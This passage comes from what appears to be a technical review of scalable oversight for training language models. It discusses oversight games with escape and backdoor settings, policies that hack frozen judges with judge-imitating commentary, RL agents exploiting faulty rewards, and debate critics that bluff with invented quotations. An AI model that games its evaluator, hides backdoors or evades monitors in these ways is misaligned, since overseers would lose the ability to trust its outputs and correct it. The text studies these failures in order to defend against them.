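A more formal treatment of the gap comes from Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*. They model oversight as a game between a guard, which tries to catch bad behavior, and an opponent, which tries to escape detection. Each model has one Elo rating as a guard and another as an opponent. If these ratings are G and H, the guard wins with probability

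1/(1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

The formula depends only on the difference between G and H, which seems to favour the gap account, but G and H are ratings at the particular game. Engels and colleagues then ask how these ratings depend on a model's general ability, which they measure by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers.

The framework assumes that each player's game rating rises linearly with its general ability, within the range where ability makes a difference. If the guard has general ability g and game rating G, and the opponent has h and H, then G − H = c + m₁g − m₂h, where m₁ and m₂ are the slopes and c reflects which side the game favours. If the slopes are equal, the difference in ratings depends only on g − h, which is the gap account. If m₂ is zero, a more capable opponent gains nothing and only the guard's ability matters, which is the quality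 account. The framework allows either account, so experiments have to determine the slopes.

The slopes differed greatly across four games:

- In Debate, two models argued for opposite answers and a judge picked a winner. The judge's rating usually rose with general ability, but the debaters' stayed flat.
- In Wargames, a simulated AI tried to escape from a company while another model monitored it. Again, only the monitor's rating rose.
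- In Mafia, a party game about finding a hidden killer, both ratings rose, and the rating for detection rose faster.
- In Backdoor Code, one model hid harmful behavior in a program and another inspected it. The attacker's rating rose much faster than the inspector's.

Backdoor Code looks like the best case for the gap account, but it is weak evidence. More capable attackers won more often because more of their backdoors worked, and the attacker's ability made no difference to whether the inspector caught a working backdoor. Debate is also weak evidence for the quality account, because equal improvements in the two debaters may cancel out. Its setup also differs from training, where a policy usually has no opponent pointing out its errors.

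Engels and colleagues also estimate the chance of successfully overseeing a system whose general rating is 400 points above the guard's. The chance is 51.7% in Debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. These estimates assume *nested* oversight, where a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees the next. Every step has to succeed, but each covers a smaller gap than a single step would. For example, in a game with equal slopes that favours the guard by 400 points, one step across a 400-point gap succeeds 50% of the time. Two steps of 200 points each succeed 76% of the time, so both succeed 58% of the time. The estimate for each of the four games uses the number of steps that works best in that game.

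The Debate figure is less encouraging than it looks, because a judge who guesses is right half the time. All four figures are also extrapolations, since the general ratings of the models tested span only 274 points. More importantly, none of the games involved training. The opponents were prompted models, which don't get thousands of attempts to learn what a particular guard misses.

### More capable agents with the same faulty reward

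The best experimental support for the gap account comes from outside language models. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) kept the evaluator fixed and varied the agent. They wrote nine faulty reward functions for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, responding to an epidemic, giving insulin and playing an Atari game. Depending on the task, the largest agents had 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest.

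In five of the nine cases, more capable agents earned more of the faulty reward but did worse on the true objective. In one traffic task, cars had to merge onto a highway. The true objective was a short average commute, but the reward was for high average speed. Smaller agents learned to merge, which slightly slowed the other cars, while larger agents learned to stop the merging car completely. For example, if nineteen cars drive at 30 metres per second while the twentieth is stopped, the average speed is 28.5. If merging would slow all twenty to 27, stopping the car earns more reward, even though its passenger never arrives.

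The change was abrupt in four of the five cases. Agents below a certain size behaved acceptably, but larger ones used a different strategy and the true reward fell sharply. Gao and colleagues and Wang each tested only two policy sizes, so neither could rule out such a threshold. All of their policies may have been too small to find a strategy that a larger one would discover.

Larger agents did not cause this harm in the other four cases. In the Atari game Riverraid, one reward encouraged the agent to survive without shooting. Larger agents steered better, so they survived longer and scored more points, which was the true objective. Whether extra ability was harmful therefore depended on the flaw in the reward. Pan and colleagues found that agents did not exploit rewards that were closely correlated with the true objective, although they still exploited some rewards with a substantial correlation.

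The rewards were short formulas written by hand, so the study did not test evaluators of different sizes. One possible reason its results differ from those for language models is that an agent that has to learn to drive may need a large network before it can carry out the harmful strategy. Wang's policies needed no new ability, because training only had to increase how often they gave the kinds of wrong answer that the judge already accepted. The policy's ability may therefore matter mainly when a weakness is too hard for a smaller policy to exploit. Raychev and colleagues' results would fit this, since their largest policy declined early with one kind of judge but not with the other.

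### A reward model that suits one policy and not another

An evaluator can also become less useful for a stronger policy even if the policy does not exploit it. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* proves that the same reward model can work well for one policy and poorly for another. This is because the speed of training depends on the *reward variance*, which is how widely the reward model's scores for that policy's own answers are spread. If V is the average variance at the start of training, the time needed to raise the reward by a given amount is at least proportional to V^(−1/3), other things being equal.

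Suppose a reward model gives 0.1 to nonsense and 0.9 to any sensible answer. If a weak policy writes nonsense half the time, its rewards have a variance of 0.16. If a stronger policy writes nonsense 1% of the time, the variance is 0.0063, about 25 times lower, so the minimum training time is about three times as long. The reward model is equally accurate in both cases, but the stronger policy rarely writes two answers that receive different rewards.

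GRPO's rescaling of the scores doesn't solve this problem. When the stronger policy writes eight answers to a prompt, all eight get the same score about 92% of the time, and those groups provide no training signal. When noise makes the scores of sensible answers differ slightly, GRPO enlarges the differences, and the policy learns from the noise.

The proof that different policies need different reward models uses a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for every possible answer. Experiments with language models of up to 8B parameters support the broader theory about variance. The result is about how fast policies learn, so it is not evidence that stronger policies exploit their evaluators more. It is a reason to judge an evaluator in relation to the policy it will train. A larger reward model would help the stronger policy in the example only if it could also distinguish good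 answers from adequate ones.

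## Whether a weaker evaluator can be enough, and what helps it

An evaluator weaker than the policy might still be good enough if an evaluator's skill matters more than its size relative to the policy. To reward the policy correctly, it would have to recognize good answers that it couldn't have produced. Developers can help a weak evaluator by having a critic argue against each answer, combining several evaluators, or letting the evaluator read the policy's internal states.

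### Checking an answer and producing one

Some answers are much easier to check than to find. Finding the factors of 8,051 by trying the primes in order takes 23 divisions, because the smaller factor, 83, is the 23rd prime. Checking the answer 83 × 97 takes one multiplication. A judge too slow to factor large numbers could therefore still train a policy to do it.

In other cases the judge has to redo the work. Suppose a solution reduces 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the two sixes. The method is invalid, but the answer is right. A judge that notices the bad step still doesn't know whether the answer is correct, so it has to do the division itself. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, describe this difficulty in their own maths experiment, where the judge has to decide whether the final answer is right, however the policy reached it. (RLAIF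 is reinforcement learning from AI feedback.)

Language models seem to be better at checking answers than at solving problems. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested five models on programming problems and logic puzzles. The models solved 60% to 74% of the problems and judged proposed answers correctly 76% to 91% of the time. The comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of checking, because a verifier that accepted every answer would be right as often as the solver, but the models still did better than that baseline.

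### The theoretical case for debate

Debate is a way for a judge to evaluate answers it can't check alone. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training two AI systems to argue in front of a human. Each system gives an answer, and the two take turns making short statements. The human then decides which system gave the most true and useful information. That system wins and the other loses.

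The board game Go shows why a weaker evaluator might be enough. A novice can't tell whether a superhuman program has chosen a good move. But if a second copy of the program replies and the two finish the game, the novice can count the score. The right move depends on an enormous tree of possible games, and one game between strong players gives evidence about the whole tree.

Irving and colleagues make this precise by replacing the human with an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. H alone can answer questions in the class P. If one player supplies a proposed solution x for H to check, the pair can answer questions in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. If an opponent then replies with y, the answer is yes when some x makes H accept whatever y the opponent chooses. More turns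 allow harder questions, and if the number of turns can grow polynomially with the question's length, perfect play settles every question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time.

For example, suppose Alice claims to know how many primes are in a range of about a million numbers. She states a count for the whole range and for each half. If her total is false, her count for at least one half must be false too, and Bob points to that half. Alice then splits it, and they continue. After 20 splits they reach a single number, and the judge tests whether it is prime. The judge has checked 20 sums and one number instead of a million numbers. If Alice's total was true, Bob cannot win.

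The theorem assumes perfect players with unlimited computing power, and Irving and colleagues present it only as an analogy for real systems. Their proposal rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and they say only experiments can show whether this holds for a given task. Training must also find good strategies and keep them, and the judge must be able to correctly assess the statement on which a debate ends. The players must be unable to fake the evidence they reveal. For example, two people can't usefully debate how a coin landed if nobody can look at it. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) adds that models' skill at refuting arguments has to keep up with their skill at making them.

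Unlimited computing power is a particularly strong assumption, because finding the flaw in a complicated lie could take far more work than inventing it. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) shows that, for questions with suitable debating rules, the player arguing for the correct answer can score higher on average even when its own computing time is limited.

Irving and colleagues also suggested training a model on the human's verdicts to judge most debates. They expected that this model wouldn't need to be as capable as the players, because judging a debate should be easier than taking part in one.

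Early tests only partly supported this idea. In Irving and colleagues' experiment, the judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit, and having two players choose the pixels raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. With language models, *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) found that debate beat asking the judge directly when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't. When the judge and debaters had the same information, the results were mixed.

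### Training a policy with a critic

In 2026, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested debate during reinforcement learning. The policy was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, and the judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that stayed frozen. The paper gives neither model's parameter count, so the size ratio is unknown. The judge could solve 66.7% of the test problems on its own. The policy's accuracy started slightly below that and soon exceeded it.

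The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school students. Kenton and colleagues used the known answers to measure accuracy but not to compute the reward. In the baseline, the judge read the policy's solution and voted eight times on whether the answer was correct, and the reward was the share of votes in favour.

In the debate version, the same network also played a critic, using a different prompt. The critic read the problem and the solution and wrote a short critique. The solver and the critic each reasoned privately before writing, and the judge saw only what they chose to present. The judge read the problem, the solution and the critique before voting. If six of the eight votes accepted the solution, the solver got a reward of 0.75 and the critic got 0.25. Training updated the network on its work in both roles.

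Without a critic, the policy hacked the judge. The policy's reward kept rising, while its accuracy peaked and then fell. It learned to add commentary to its solutions that imitated the judge or an approving reviewer. About 90% of solutions contained such commentary 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. The judge's written verdicts shrank from about 3,000 words to 500, so the judge used less computation on each vote as the policy learned to fool it.

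Such tricks also seem to carry over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill does. When Kenton and colleagues trained on only a fifth of the problems, a policy rewarded by an answer checker did much worse on new problems than on the ones it had practised. When a judge gave the reward, it fell much less on new problems. One likely reason is that the same trick can fool a judge on almost any question.

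The judge stayed reliable for much longer with a critic. Kenton and colleagues measured reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 when all of a judge's verdicts are right and about 0 when they are unrelated to the truth. If 75% of answers were correct, a judge that accepted nearly everything would be right about 75% of the time, but its coefficient would be close to 0. The coefficient held steady in the debate runs but fell throughout training in the baseline.

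Accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% with a judge alone, 74.7% with a judge and a critic (debate), and 77.3% when an answer checker supplied the reward. Adding the critic closed about 45% of the gap between the judge and the checker. The paper reports a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak than the judge alone, but notes that this is overconfident because the calculation treats several answers to the same problem as independent. There were three runs without a critic, four debate runs with different instructions for the critic, and one run with the checker.

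The practical benefit is probably larger than the two-point difference. Without known answers, a developer couldn't tell when the baseline was near its peak and should be stopped. The debate runs stayed near their peak for many steps, so the stopping point mattered much less.

Other ways of helping the judge didn't work. When the judge compared two solutions instead of assessing one, the policy hacked it faster than in the baseline. Making the solver write short numbered steps lowered peak accuracy, and accuracy then dropped quickly. Preliminary runs with a frozen critic did no better than runs without a critic, so Kenton and colleagues concluded that the critic has to learn along with the solver. In another experiment they mention, which used best-of-n selection instead of training, adding a critic helped but optimizing it added little.

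### A cheaper judge and a longer debate

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge without making it smaller, by switching off the same Flash Lite model's reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words. This judge can rarely solve the problems itself. For an exchange of 1,200 tokens, cutting the reply from 3,000 words (about 4,000 tokens) to 50 would save roughly three quarters of the judge's computation per vote, not counting the further savings from switching off its hidden reasoning.

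The policy hacked this judge faster than the standard one. Adding a critic slowed the decline in accuracy, and letting the solver answer the critique slowed it more. With both, accuracy came close to what the standard judge had achieved with a critique alone. The rebuttal made no difference with the standard judge, whose verdicts one critique had already kept steady.

Even with the rebuttal, the weakened judge was less reliable than the standard one from the start, but its reliability declined about as slowly as the standard judge's did with a critique. Kenton and colleagues suggest that how fast reliability declines may matter more for accuracy than where it starts. That would be another reason not to choose a judge by its accuracy before training.

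### Critics that bluff

The critic gets its reward when the judge rejects the solution, even if the solution is correct. In preliminary runs with no limit on length, critiques kept getting longer, and the critic won on almost every problem because the judge favoured long arguments. Kenton and colleagues then limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalized any excess. This stopped the critic from dominating but left less room to explain a subtle mistake. They think debate training will usually lead to judge hacking unless developers place restrictions like this on the players.

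With the weakened judge, the critic mostly bluffed by inventing quotations from the solution or falsely claiming that the solver had misread the problem, and it added bold type and capital letters for emphasis. The solver's rebuttals then became just as forceful. Critics facing the standard judge were more honest and often pointed out steps the solver had skipped, but they also quibbled over the wording of problems.

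Instructions did little to change this. The standard prompt told the critic to confirm correct solutions, and it often did early in training, but by the end it rarely did. The reward also overrode a prompt that told the solver to give wrong answers, and training still raised the solver's accuracy to roughly the usual peak. Kenton and colleagues call this a fairly mild test, since a model that had learned to deceive might be harder to correct than one that was told to.

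Debate also made training slower. Only about half of each batch trained the solver, and Kenton and colleagues had to cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep training stable. Solving and criticizing may interfere with each other when one network does both, but using two networks would double the memory needed.

### When a judge can use a critic

Kenton and colleagues also tested whether the critic or the judge was limiting debate. They froze the solver and trained critics on the known answers. A critic rewarded for giving the right verdict itself learned to do so reasonably well, but one rewarded for getting the judge to give the right verdict improved only slowly. The policy could therefore recognize more mistakes than it could persuade the judge to accept.

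Elasky and colleagues had found a similar limit with models they didn't train. In their experiments, a strong model proposed an answer, the same model acting as a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker judge decided whether the answer was right. They compared this with *consultancy*, in which the proposer defends its answer and nobody challenges it. They scored the judge by macro-F1, which averages how well the judge identifies correct answers and how well it identifies wrong ones, so a judge can't score well by accepting everything.

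| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Solve rates (proposer, judge) | Change in judge's score with debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7%, 65.2% | +7.3 or +14.0 points, depending on the prompt |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2%, 52.0% | −0.2 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7%, 59.0% | +1.4, not significant |
| Logic puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5%, 12.5% | +14.0 |
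| Logic puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5%, 28.8% | +15.7 |

A judge's ability to solve a task was a poor predictor of whether debate would help the judge. Gemini 3 Flash could solve only an eighth of the puzzles, yet a critic helped it a great deal. The judges that gained nothing could solve more than half of their problems.

In the three pairings that improved, the critic was better than the judge alone at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge mostly stopped checking once it had a critique to read. The share of gpt-oss-20B's correct verdicts that rested on its own verification fell from 67–82% without a critic to 16–31% with one. With a critic, the model tended to summarize the critique instead of testing it.

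When debate helped, it mainly made the judge accept wrong answers less often, lowering the rate by 7 to 10 points. Those are the mistakes that judge hacking exploits. Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. Further rounds changed little, which fits Kenton and colleagues' result for their standard judge but not for their weakened one.

Five pairings can't establish a general rule, and the ones that improved also used the most capable models. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, an updated account that adds mathematics, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal describe the condition as a minimum level of capability that the judge must exceed. Gemini 3 Flash could solve so few puzzles that this capability can't simply be skill at the task. It may be closer to the ability to test someone else's claim.

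Another team that trained with debate at about the same time saw its critics exploit the judge, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, much more severely. The critics learned to condemn every solution in harsh language, and the judge rejected more and more correct answers. In a version with more turns, the critic first agreed with the solver, then attacked in its last turn, when the solver could no longer reply. Kenton and colleagues point out that the team's policy, Qwen3-30B-A3B, could already solve most of the easier maths problems the team used. They think this is why the team limited the policy's reasoning to 768 tokens.

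This judge counted as weak because of its low skill, although it used more computation per token than the policy, which has only about 3 billion active parameters. In another run, where the same model served as both policy and judge, the judge held out longer but also rejected more correct answers over time.

The solver's accuracy rose throughout both runs, which is possible because training compares answers with one another. If a judge accepts 20% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones, correct answers still get a higher average reward, so the solver learns to produce them. But the signal is weak and would vanish if the critic won every time. Under the Llama judge, the solver did better with a critic than without one, though each version had only one run.

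### Debate as a partial amplified overseer

Debate brings back part of the amplified overseer, because the evaluation now includes extra calls to the policy. The critic is the policy itself, so it improves as the policy does. A frozen judge still falls further behind, but it only needs to follow an argument that a stronger model has found.

These calls add to the cost of evaluation. Consider again a 70B policy that reads a 200-token prompt and writes a 1,000-token answer, with a 7B judge that votes eight times. Suppose each critique or rebuttal is 200 tokens long but takes 1,000 tokens to write, including private reasoning. The table gives the cost of judging one answer as a multiple of the cost of writing it.

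| Arrangement | Policy's arguments | Judge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B judge alone, 3,000 tokens per vote | 0 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| One critique, 3,000 tokens per vote | 1.8 | 2.9 | 4.8 |
| Critique and rebuttal, 70 tokens per vote | 3.8 | 1.1 | 4.9 |
| 70B judge alone, one vote of 3,000 tokens | 0 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

With these numbers, debate with a judge that writes very little takes as much computation in total as debate with one that reasons at length, because the extra round of debate cancels the saving. Debate with a small judge also takes more computation than a single verdict from a judge as large as the policy. Its main advantage is therefore that a frozen model, which developers may have more reason to trust, still makes the decision.

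In Christiano's scheme, the calls to the agent are meant to help the overseer reach a good judgement, whereas a critic in a debate is trying to win. The critic's arguments help the judge only if the judge finds true objections more persuasive than false ones, so the assumption that lying is harder than refuting a lie has to hold for that judge. The critics' bluffing suggests that this assumption sometimes fails for weak judges.

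### Several small reward models

A reward model that outputs only a score can't use an argument, but several of them can be used to check one another. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* trained groups of five reward models, with 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion parameters each, for a policy with 1.4 billion parameters and a gold evaluator with 7 billion. The models in each group learned from the same comparisons and differed only in the random starting values of their final layer and the order of their training data.

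The paper tested three ways of combining the scores. One takes the mean and another takes the lowest score. The third subtracts a penalty for disagreement, giving

mean − λ × variance,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose four models give an answer 1 point and the fifth wrongly gives it 6. The mean is 2, so this answer would beat one that all five models score at 1.5. The lowest score is 1, and with λ = 0.5 the penalized score is 2 − 0.5 × 4 = 0, so under either of these rules the other answer wins.

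With best-of-n sampling from up to 12,500 answers, groups of 44-million-parameter models reached final gold scores about 30% higher on average than single models. The gain was about 75% when a quarter of the training labels were flipped to imitate human disagreement. Using the group's lowest score, or penalizing disagreement among its models, prevented overoptimization with or without the flipped labels. Averaging the models' scores still led to overoptimization when labels were flipped.

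With PPO, the two cautious rules reduced overoptimization but didn't stop it without a KL penalty. Adding a small penalty of 0.01 stopped it with no notable loss of quality. A single reward model needed a penalty twenty times as large, which considerably limited the policy's improvement.

Five reward models take five times as much computation as one, but the total is still small if the models are small. Scoring an answer with five 44-million-parameter models takes about 16% as much computation as writing it with the 1.4-billion-parameter policy, compared with 93% for a single 1.3-billion-parameter model. The ensemble also removes the need to pretrain a larger model, though this saves nothing if the developer already has one. Combining models still helped at 1.3 billion parameters, but scoring with five models of that size takes over four times as much computation as writing the answer.

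*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reduces the computation further by giving one reward model three final layers that each produce a score, so three scores take hardly more computation than one. With a policy and reward model of 1.3 billion parameters each and a gold model of 6.7 billion, ordinary PPO overoptimized, and the paper reports that using the three-layer ensemble made up for the resulting loss in gold-model score.

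An ensemble helps only where its members disagree. If all five models learned from the same data that longer answers are better, they will all overrate padding, and even the lowest score will be too high. Heads that share the rest of their network are even less likely to disagree. A developer can correct shared mistakes only with outside information, for example by retraining on new labels or sending doubtful cases to a stronger judge.

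### Reward models that read the policy's internal states

Christiano hoped that an overseer could see some of the reasoning behind an action. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives a reward model a limited form of this access. Its method, R2M, passes the reward model the policy's *hidden states*, the lists of numbers that the policy's last layer computes for each token.

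A small attention module uses the reward model's final representation of the text to pick out relevant information from the policy's hidden states. The reward model then scores a weighted average of that original representation and the module's output. All the weight is on the original representation at the start of training, and it gradually shifts towards the module's output.

After each policy update, R2M also adjusts the attention module and the scoring layer, while the rest of the reward model stays frozen. This training needs no new human labels, because it uses the highest-scoring answer in each group of answers to a prompt as the preferred one and the lowest-scoring answer as the rejected one. A second term in the loss spreads out the scores within a group, since late in training the policy's answers become so similar that the reward model can hardly separate them.

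Huang and colleagues trained 3B and 8B policies with an 8B reward model. The table shows the policies' win rates on AlpacaEval 2, corrected for answer length, after training with RLOO, which compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the other answers in its group.

| Reward model | 3B policy | 8B policy |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 21.9% | 28.4% |
| Scoring layer updated, no hidden states | 23.2% | 31.0% |
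| R2M | 24.8% | 34.5% |

For the 8B policy, replacing the hidden states with random noise lowered the result to 25.4%, worse than with the ordinary frozen reward model, so the gain seems to depend on information in those states. On a separate set of human-style comparisons, the reward model's accuracy rose from 72.3% to 77.4% after training with the smaller policy and to 78.6% with the larger one.

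R2M adds little computation. It copies hidden states that the policy has already computed. With the 8B policy, its attention module has about 34 million parameters, or 0.4% of the reward model's total. If the two models run on different machines, a 512-token answer requires sending about 4 megabytes of hidden states. Huang and colleagues suggest placing a copy of the attention module beside the policy to avoid most of this traffic.

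It is less clear how well R2M prevents overoptimization. Because the reward model supplies its own labels, it can reinforce its own mistakes. If it overrates a padded answer, that answer may become the preferred example in the next update. Policies trained with R2M moved further from their starting point and earned higher rewards. Huang and colleagues take this as a sign of more effective training, but the same pattern appears when a policy exploits its evaluator. AlpacaEval's results also come from an AI judge, so they can't show which explanation is right.

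Once the reward depends on the policy's hidden states, training might eventually favour states that raise the score, just as it favours words that do. The experiments also don't show whether access to these states could make up for an evaluator's small size, because the reward model was as large as one policy and nearly three times the size of the other.
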